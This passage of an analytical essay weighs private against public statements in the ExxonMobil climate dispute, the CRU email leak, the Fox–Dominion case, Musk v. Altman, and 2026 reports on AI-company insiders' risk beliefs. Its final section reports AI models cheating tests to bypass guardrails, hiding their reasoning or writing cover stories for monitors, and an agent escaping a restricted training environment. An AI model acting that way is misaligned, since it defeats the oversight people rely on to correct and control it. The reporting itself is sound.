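Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had paid for the review to defend itself in lawsuits, that no peer-reviewed journal had published it, and that Swarup had cited it without mentioning the payment. These are reasons to read Neuendorf carefully, but they do not answer her criticisms. She was right that the coders were not blind, and a high rate of agreement between two people who share a view does not rule out a shared bias.

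Their better reply was that Swarup had not challenged any of their findings about the 187 documents. They had published the quotations behind every label, so ExxonMobil could have paid outside coders to recode the texts or shown that a few labels were wrong. Bias in borderline cases could shift the percentages, but it would have to be enormous to turn 12% into 80%. Neuendorf's point about readers is correct and limits what "misled" can mean here. The study shows that the advertorials gave a misleading picture, but it did not measure how many people believed it.

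The choice of internal papers is a more serious weakness. Journalists had published 28 of the 32, and journalists looking for a story about what Exxon knew would naturally prefer papers showing that it knew a lot. Coding by rule prevents researchers from ignoring documents in their sample, but it cannot correct for how others chose those documents. The full archive is far larger. According to ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021), the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed more than 4.2 million company documents before dropping an investigation in 2018.

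### ExxonMobil's forecasts and the New York trial

The internal papers also contained numbers, which leave less room for interpretation than sentences. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal papers and peer-reviewed publications. They found 16, in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, often with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

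They digitized each graph and compared it with the temperatures later recorded, up to 2019. A projection passed if it matched the observed trend within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed, four predicted too little warming, and two predicted too much. A second test corrected for wrong guesses about future emissions, since even a good climate model will give a bad forecast from the wrong amount of carbon dioxide. Twelve passed this test. The average projection was 0.20 °C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent research.

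Each projection also received a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no better than predicting no change. The average was 67% for all 16 projections and at least 72% for those from the company's own models. For comparison, the forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

These results show that the company's scientists had good information. They are weaker evidence of what executives believed, because nobody in 1982 could know that a forecast would prove accurate, and an executive may have read an accurate forecast and distrusted it. Executives could know, however, that the company's researchers thought such forecasts were worth making. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that there was not "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". His scientists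 had been making such predictions for about two decades, and published more in 2003. The projections cannot show whether Raymond was dismissing work he knew to be sound or work he sincerely thought poor. Answering that would require his private papers from around that time.

In a separate case, New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of telling investors that it used one estimate of the future cost of climate regulation while using another internally. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled in 2019 that the state had failed to prove that the company misled shareholders. ExxonMobil presents the ruling as a vindication and reproduces a New York Daily News editorial, which said the two sets of figures "didn't describe the same thing". If so, the difference between the figures was not a gap between public and private claims. But the case was about accounting for investors, so the ruling does not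 refute the comparison of internal papers with advertorials.

### "Hide the decline"

Scientists at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit (CRU), which compiles one of the main records of global temperature, were accused of overstating the danger of climate change. In November 2009, weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, a hacker published more than 1,000 emails that CRU staff had sent or received since 1996.

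The most famous is a message that Phil Jones, the unit's director at the time of the hack, sent to colleagues in November 1999. He wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Thermometers had just recorded 1998 as the warmest year to date, so scientists could not have been covering up a cooling world, as many people took the message to mean.

The decline was in tree-ring density. Thermometer records go back only about 150 years in most places, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from other evidence, such as the density of the wood that trees add each summer. In some northern forests, density rose and fell with temperature until about 1960, then declined while thermometers showed warming. Keith Briffa, a colleague of Jones at the CRU, had described this mismatch in *Nature* in 1998. "Mike" was Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who had plotted thermometer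 readings alongside his own estimates of past temperatures in the same journal.

Jones was preparing a graph of three estimates of past temperatures for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. He cut off Briffa's line at 1960, attached thermometer readings to the end of all three, and smoothed over the joins, so that each looked like one continuous estimate. Readers could not see that the tree rings behind Briffa's line had stopped tracking temperature. Anyone who knew this might have asked whether the same trees had also missed warm periods centuries earlier.

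Several inquiries examined the affair in 2010. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee decided that "hide the decline" was shorthand for discarding data known to be wrong, and not part of a systematic attempt to mislead. This seems too generous, because the tree-ring measurements were accurate but had stopped being a good guide to temperature. A panel under Lord Oxburgh read 11 of the unit's papers and found no deliberate scientific malpractice, though critics complained that the university had helped to choose the papers.

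Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, led the most detailed British inquiry. His team had no doubt about the scientists' rigour and honesty, but found that they had consistently failed to be open with critics who asked for data. It also judged the 1999 graph misleading. The team thought that cutting off a line or joining two kinds of data could be legitimate, but that Jones should have explained both steps in the caption or the text.

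By Herring and Robinson's definitions, the graph was at least a misleading omission, and the word "hide" suggests that Jones knew what his editing would do. The omission resembles the loss of "probably" from the British dossier on Iraq, but in this case Briffa had already published the awkward facts in a leading journal. The email is therefore decent evidence that Jones tidied up the graph for a general audience, but very weak evidence that he privately doubted global warming.

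Other emails also looked worse in isolation. In October 2009 the American scientist Kevin Trenberth wrote that "we can't account for the lack of warming at the moment" and called this a travesty. He had already made the same complaint publicly that year, in a paper arguing that scientists lacked the instruments to track where all the extra heat was going.

A message from Briffa in September 1999 is more awkward for the scientists because it shows real private doubt about a prominent claim. He told colleagues, including Mann, that there was "pressure to present a nice tidy story" about unprecedented warming, and that he thought recent warmth had probably been matched about 1,000 years earlier. But Briffa was questioning how unusual the warming was, not whether people were causing it, and he and a colleague had published cautions about such estimates that May. The IPCC's 2001 report left some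 room for his view by calling it "likely" that the 1990s had been the warmest decade of the millennium in the Northern Hemisphere.

Russell's team estimated that the published material was less than 0.3% of what was on the unit's backup server, and the police closed their investigation in 2012 without identifying who had selected it. If the hacker was looking for embarrassing lines, finding a few proves little, as with any search by an opponent. The collection may also have lacked messages that would have hurt the scientists, since Jones had asked Mann in 2008 to delete emails about an IPCC report. The absence of anything worse is therefore only weak evidence in the scientists' favor.

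Five Associated Press reporters read all the published emails, about a million words, in December 2009 and concluded that the scientists had stonewalled sceptics but had not faked the science. To test the science, Russell's team downloaded temperature data from public sources, wrote its own program and produced trends similar to the CRU's within two days. That result supports the CRU's temperature record whatever Jones meant by "hide", but it does not establish whether he was candid.

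### What Fox News hosts said to each other

After the November 2020 US presidential election, guests and some hosts on Fox News claimed that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had switched votes from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Dominion sued Fox News for defamation in Delaware, seeking $1.6 billion. Because Dominion counted as a public figure, the *Sullivan* standard required it to prove that Fox knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Its lawyers obtained thousands of messages through discovery and questioned hosts and executives under oath.

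The messages Dominion made public in February 2023 were unusually explicit. On 18 November 2020 the host Tucker Carlson texted his fellow host Laura Ingraham that Sidney Powell, a lawyer promoting the story, "is lying by the way". Ingraham called Powell "a complete nut". The next day Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company, watched Powell and Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani present their claims, and in an email he called the presentation "really crazy stuff". Sean Hannity, another host, testified that he had not believed Powell's story "for one second".

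In some ways these comparisons are much stronger than those in the two climate disputes. The private and public statements are often only days apart and concern the same factual claim. Carlson and Ingraham had little reason to fake disbelief to each other, particularly when so many of their viewers believed the story. Hannity's testimony is slightly weaker evidence, since by then he was a witness in an expensive lawsuit, but the admission was embarrassing.

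Fox complained that Dominion had cherry-picked quotations and stripped them of context, and that many came from people who had no part in the broadcasts at issue. The last point weakens the evidence, because the standard applies to the people responsible for a broadcast, not to their colleagues. Carlson is a good example of how difficult the comparison can be. The day after his text to Ingraham, he told his viewers that Powell had produced no evidence when his programme asked for it. That was milder than "lying", but hardly an endorsement. Dominion's case against his programme concerned an interview two months later with Mike Lindell, a businessman who repeated the allegations on air.

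For some other hosts, the evidence was about what they had read. Powell forwarded Maria Bartiromo an email from a supposed source who also claimed that the wind spoke to her. Bartiromo interviewed Powell about Dominion the next day without telling viewers about the email, which she later agreed under oath was nonsense. This could support a finding of recklessness even if Bartiromo sincerely believed the broader story of a stolen election.

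Judge Eric Davis ruled on 31 March 2023 that it was "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the disputed statements about Dominion was true. He also rejected Fox's defence that it had only reported newsworthy allegations. But he left it to a jury to decide whether the people responsible had known the claims were false or had acted recklessly. The jury never decided this, because Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million to settle the case on 18 April, just after the jury was sworn in. Fox acknowledged the judge's rulings that certain claims about Dominion were false, but did not admit that anyone had known it at the time.

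The settlement therefore left open the question that the messages were supposed to help resolve. Its size suggests that Fox feared losing, but a company may also pay to keep its executives off the witness stand. The published messages are good evidence that several prominent people at Fox privately rejected the story and that the network kept giving it airtime, but they are less conclusive about each host who presented it.

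Supran and Oreskes classified ExxonMobil's papers using set rules. Doing the same with all of Fox's messages would have added little, because colleagues' doubts do not show what a particular host believed. Counting is useful when the accusation is about emphasis, since each advertisement may be defensible even if the pattern is not. An accusation that a particular person lied depends on that person's own words, read together with the messages around them.

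## What did OpenAI's founders say about AI danger in private?

A lawsuit also made private records of OpenAI's founders public. Musk started OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. It was a nonprofit laboratory whose stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following year. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. The case is Musk v. Altman, often called Musk v. OpenAI.

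Through discovery, Musk's lawyers obtained emails, texts and Brockman's personal journal. OpenAI published more emails on its website to defend itself. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. (*Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026). Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, published in The Verge, summarises the first few dozen exhibits by number.

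On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as OpenAI (2025) had argued in a motion the previous October. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise or tried to find out what they believed about AI. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

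### Altman and Musk in 2015

Altman publicly warned about AI before OpenAI existed. In a blog post in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post, he asked governments to regulate its development, although he thought such intelligence was probably decades away. Around the start of June, he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, also quotes him saying that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit maybe $100 billion to AI safety.

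His private emails to Musk from the same year are calmer. On 25 May he wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. On 24 June, in Exhibit 5, he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". In October, in Exhibit 7, he suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

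Someone who thought AI was dangerous would propose safeguards like these, but so would someone who wanted Musk's support. Musk had told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Altman's email about the "second key" also asked him for money. Altman's blog posts are arguably better evidence of his beliefs than the emails, even though they were public, because he wrote them before he had an AI laboratory to promote. The emails are compatible with his claim about the end of the world, but they don't repeat it or show how seriously he meant it.

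Musk's emails are more convincing, since he was the donor and had nobody to win over. In a November 2015 email to Altman (Exhibit 12), he offered to give the project whatever time was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI was potentially the "biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He had described the threat to the public in almost the same terms. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks of AI.

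In April 2016 Musk also emailed Jensen Huang of Nvidia, asking him to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He described OpenAI as a nonprofit that aimed to build AGI safely, and joked that he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell". Huang promised him one of the first units. The joke did nothing to help Musk get the computer, so it is a small piece of evidence that his worry was real.

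OpenAI's launch announcement on 11 December 2015 was less alarming than what Musk was writing in private, even though the launch was an obvious opportunity to frighten people for publicity. In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). They added that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could "damage society" (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, 2015), but did not mention extinction. While discussing names in November, Musk had asked for one that "doesn't sound too ominous" and that didn't suggest they were replacing humans. However, he and Altman had already made the frightening version of the argument in public under their own names.

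### Was openness safe?

The founders also had a private doubt about one of their main public messages, that AI should be shared widely. Musk and Altman had been arguing for this in interviews. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared such sharing to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the released email sent Musk a link to that post and warned him that his approach might increase the danger.

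Sutskever largely accepted the point. He told the other founders that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

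In this exchange the founders expressed more worry in private than in public, so it is an example of understatement. They didn't hide the worry for long, though the public didn't hear the part about recruitment. By March Brockman had drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI also said on an early version of its website that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

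### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

From 2016, the founders' private messages were often about who would control AGI. Musk especially feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

In the summer of 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email, which became Exhibit 158. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. But they told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they asked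 Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

This email is strong evidence of what the two founders who wrote it believed, because neither recipient wanted to hear it and sending it was likely to do them serious harm. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. The email also contained unflattering admissions. The two founders said they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. And although OpenAI was created to build AGI safely, they had "not been seriously considering the implications" of success, because it had seemed such a hubristic thing to plan for. That looks more like wishful thinking or distraction than like pretending to be afraid.

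A dictator with an obedient AGI is a different danger from an AGI that nobody can control, so private fear of the first does not confirm public warnings about the second. Sutskever mentioned the second danger that same month, on a call with Musk and Brockman about what kind of company to form. According to notes that OpenAI later published, he suggested that the mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

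Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and his link with OpenAI, was even more worried about Hassabis. In February 2018 she texted Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down (Exhibit 761). She thought it would be "fundamentally irresponsible" not to try. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down "in a meaningful way". The text is good evidence of what Zilis believed, because she was writing to someone she trusted and felt the need to add that she was not malicious. It is weaker evidence of what Musk believed, and it doesn't show whether Zilis feared Hassabis's character, his technology or his lead.

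In one private message from this period, Brockman sounded less worried about AI danger than OpenAI did in public. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it warned of machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly, and of a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritize. But Brockman's email was a pitch for more money and staff, written just after Musk had told him that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He could also have believed that the danger was serious and that his team was about to solve it.

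| Who and when | In private | In public | More alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, mid-2015 | Safety should be a first-class requirement | AI will probably end the world | Public, though partly a joke |
| Musk, 2014–15 | AI may be the biggest near-term existential threat | AI is probably the biggest existential threat | Neither |
| OpenAI's founders, late 2015 | Existential threat; a "second key" for dangerous releases | AI could damage society | Private |
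| Sutskever and Musk, around January 2016 | Openness could help someone build unsafe AI | Sharing AI widely is a good thing | Private |
| Brockman in 2018, OpenAI in 2019 | Safety nearly solved in outline | Serious risks from misdirected machines and a race | Public |

People who exaggerate a danger on purpose should usually sound calmer about it in private. These founders only sometimes did, and both times there is a plausible explanation other than disbelief in the danger.

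### Reasons to doubt the founders

The founders also discussed less noble motives openly among themselves. Three days before the launch, in Exhibit 14, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay, so it had to offer something else. On launch day Altman told Musk that the new recruits were joking about the offers they expected from DeepMind, which did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Two years later, on the September call, Musk insisted that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and in January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

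The founders did use the mission to recruit, but that doesn't show they made up the danger. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman were editing in Exhibit 14 promised a nonprofit that would spread the benefits of AI, and didn't mention catastrophe. A mission also attracts idealistic engineers whether or not the person offering it is sincere, so remarks like these hardly change the odds that the founders made up the danger.

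Altman's plan for a letter about regulation is a little more suspicious. In the June 2015 email, reproduced in The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, he suggested publishing the letter after the laboratory had got going. He would introduce it with something like "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot" about what constraints the world needed. He told Musk he was "happy to leave you off as a signatory", though the email does not explain why Musk might have wanted that. Altman was planning months ahead to present his views as recent thoughts. However, he was not inventing the opinion, since he had called for regulation on his blog that spring. He also gave a practical reason for the delay, which was that more people would support the letter once the laboratory was public. Since he thought superhuman AI was decades away, waiting a few months would not have seemed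 reckless.

The founders' rivalry with Google is harder to separate from their fear of it. Musk testified that OpenAI began with an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favour of humans (Fortune, 2026). Someone who thinks a careless rival is about to build a dangerous technology will want to beat that rival, and so will someone who just hates losing. Either could have written most of the emails in this case. Even Zilis's wish to slow Hassabis down would have suited a competitor who was behind. The rivalry does show that the founders' fear seldom made them want to go slower themselves. In December 2016 Musk complained to colleagues that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because "sense of urgency is not as high".

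OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt used this against Musk at the trial, implying over hours of questions that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The history partly supports Savitt. Musk was willing to turn OpenAI into a company in 2017 if he controlled it, tried to build a rival to Google inside Tesla after he left, and founded his own for-profit AI company, xAI, in 2023. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman had a strong motive to make the exchange sound bad.

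Brockman had a similar doubt in 2017. In his journal for 6 November, he noted a conversation with Zilis in which it seemed obvious that Musk would not risk his personal fortune on OpenAI or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" Musk himself had written two years earlier that action should follow belief.

Musk's behaviour is still compatible with real fear. He may have feared AGI much more in other people's hands than in his own, which would be self-serving but not insincere. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that under cross-examination he agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and said yes when Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk. Because this admission hurt his case, it is more informative than his telling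 the jury that AI "could kill us all". A PC Gamer writer who went through the documents, and who otherwise thought Musk changeable, concluded that he had seemed "committed and sincere" at the time.

Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was never sincere about the founding mission, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that safety was Musk's pretext, so both sides would have gained from private messages ridiculing the danger. Yet no founder privately dismisses the danger in Field's list, which runs to 30 April. This absence is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because litigants choose their exhibits and the judge was discouraging arguments about AI risk. Still, together with the 2017 emails, it makes it likely that Musk, Brockman and Sutskever really thought AI could be catastrophic. The private evidence about Altman is thinner, because most of it comes from messages to a donor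 who already shared the fear, but it doesn't contradict his public warnings. No founder estimated the probability of a catastrophe in these messages, so the messages can't show whether anyone's public confidence was too high.

### Testimony about honesty on safety

Other witnesses accused Altman of dishonesty. Their accusations mostly concerned events in 2023, when OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive for a few days. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Much of the memo was therefore second-hand, like Dearlove's account of what the Americans were doing with their intelligence, though Sutskever had also worked with Altman for years.

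Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified about how OpenAI governed itself. She thought its failures were a reason for stronger government regulation of advanced AI, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, shared her concerns. He testified that a company that promises to put safety before profit has to make sure safety reviews happen when its rules require them.

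OpenAI's main reply came in March 2024, when it announced the results of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. The jury did not get to weigh this conclusion. In an order of 25 March 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred defence witnesses from testifying that OpenAI had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent law firm, apparently the same one. The judge reasoned that admitting this testimony would have required a "mini-trial" about the investigation. Neither the review, which OpenAI commissioned, nor the directors whose decision it examined were neutral.

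If the accusations are true, an executive misled colleagues about safety reviews and made OpenAI's products look safer than they were, which is not threat inflation. Cutting corners on safety would be only weak evidence that the executive didn't truly fear AI, though critics could cite it, because people who believe in a danger also cut corners when they are in a hurry or think a particular product is harmless.

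### Brockman's "lie"

The most damaging private sentence in the case is about OpenAI's legal structure. By autumn 2017 the talks with Musk about a for-profit company had collapsed. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk then wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing a promise not to poach staff. On 6 November Brockman used his journal to work out what to tell him.

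He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and he did not want to say it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He then drafted a more careful statement: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape".

The "lie" was thus a promise that Brockman was deciding not to make. He was not calling the danger of AI a lie, or even the nonprofit as it then existed. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that he had "called the nonprofit mission 'a lie'", which leaves out the "if" and makes his concern about lying look like an admission that he had lied.

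The rest of the entry is harder to defend. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote a few lines later. He could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", and he expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports his explanation that the line about stealing concerned whether to throw Musk off the board, which they never did.

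OpenAI argues that nobody lied, because Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms. It also argues that Musk and his staff knew the two men would have preferred a for-profit. OpenAI, as a defendant, chose which pages to publish and cut one passage from this entry, but the published pages include the sentences most damaging to it.

On 22 September, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like "to continue with the non-profit structure". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers cited this email and the journal when she refused to throw out the fraud claim in January 2026. She decided only that a jury could reasonably consider it. The email is Zilis's report of what the two men told her, and they could have changed their minds in the six weeks before the journal entry. But Brockman wrote that they were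 *still* wanting the for-profit, which suggests that they had never stopped.

The journal is therefore fairly good evidence that Brockman knew he was leaving Musk with a false impression about OpenAI's future structure. It is weaker evidence that he knowingly told Musk anything false, and weaker still that he deceived the public, since OpenAI remained a nonprofit at the time. Musk himself had been willing to change the structure that summer.

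In another entry that The Next Web quotes, Brockman also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That makes it harder to believe that OpenAI moved to a for-profit only because of the cost of computers, although that cost was real. In its own account of the dispute, OpenAI says the founders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year.

The founders' public claims about funding hold up worse than their claims about danger. In November 2015, Brockman's draft announcement mentioned $100 million. Musk told him that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he added, promising to cover whatever others did not give. He may have meant it, but in August 2017, while negotiating for control, he told his money manager to keep withholding his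 usual $5 million quarterly donation. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated about $100 million. In the lawsuit he filed a year later, he gave the figure as about $44 million, and he then testified that it was $38 million "in strict monetary terms."

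## What have leaks from AI companies shown about their current risk beliefs?

The founders' emails in Musk's lawsuit mostly date from 2015 to 2018, so they are weak evidence of what people at AI companies believe now. The evidence from 2026 is much patchier, consisting of anonymous interviews, leaked messages, and accounts from employees who resigned or signed public statements. It is mostly about what staff believe, with little about the executives who issue the warnings.

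### What anonymous sources told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models were safe to release. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, attributed this to more than two dozen "sources familiar with the internal debates". According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything they sold and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

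Mills gives two technical reasons for the alarm. The first is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for passing tests. A capable model trained this way may learn to cheat and bypass safety guardrails if that earns a higher score. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

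Some of the sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

Neither company denied the report's central claim in the replies Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The lack of a denial supports the report only weakly, because a company that advertises its caution has little reason to deny that its staff are cautious.

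The report is anonymous testimony rather than a document, so readers can't check anyone's exact words, when they said them or what they were replying to. Mills also says some of the sources were outside the two companies. The word "many" is hard to assess too. Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November. If 90% of them thought the strongest models could be released safely, 500 would still disagree, about twenty times as many people as Axios needed for its story. The report is therefore good evidence of serious alarm inside these companies, but weak evidence of how common it is.

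### What the leaders were saying that month

In November 2026, private talk at AI companies was mostly more alarmed than their executives' public statements. If the executives were exaggerating the danger, one would expect the private talk to be calmer.

Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", and that it could happen by accident or design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) adds that he and Brockman differed on the risks and safeguards. On 30 November the two published a joint statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants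 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Amodei called for laws to slow AI development in an essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The table compares these statements with what the sources told Axios.

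| Question | Sources in the Axios report | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the most powerful models be made safe? | Many employees doubt it, though some think the problem is fixable | Companies should have to show adequate safeguards at each step | Yes, and the right choices can make the risks "very small" |
| Should companies stop training more capable models? | Some insiders say yes | No, it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", within limits | No, but they should slow down |
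| Would executives put safety first? | Some employees fear they would not | They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible |

On the first two questions, the most worried sources expressed more concern than Altman and Amodei did in public. If the two leaders privately agreed with those sources, their public statements understated their concern. But the report does not show that either leader said one thing in private and another in public, because the private statements came from other people.

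The complaint that executives were out of touch is the part of the report most useful to a sceptic. It could mean that they seemed unconcerned at work after warning the public about AI, which would suggest they had overstated the risk. But Mills reports no remark in which an executive sounded unconcerned. An employee who wants to stop training altogether would probably think anyone who wants to continue is out of touch, and the executives had said publicly that they wanted to continue.

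The joint statement appeared six days after the Axios report, so it may have been partly a response to the bad publicity. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea of limits before the bad publicity, and Mills quotes Altman praising the proposal.

Both companies also pointed to delays that could hurt them competitively, which are better evidence of belief than words. Altman and Brockman wrote that in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). These delays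 would be a significant sacrifice if the companies carried them out as described, but the public knows about them mostly from the companies themselves. Some of the sacrifices were also modest. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

An earlier decision by Anthropic fits awkwardly with Amodei's assurance in November that the company would stop if necessary. In March, Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Anthropic had revised its safety policy and would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make that model safe. The revision and the assurance are compatible, since a company can lack a solution and still expect to find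 one, but the revision does show that keeping a public promise to stop is harder than making it.

Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus for its November stock market launch that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what executives believed, but it shows that Anthropic was not dismissing to investors the danger it described to the public.

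### Amodei's messages to his staff

Two leaked messages from Amodei are closer to the evidence needed to compare private and public statements, because he wrote them himself and outsiders can read his words.

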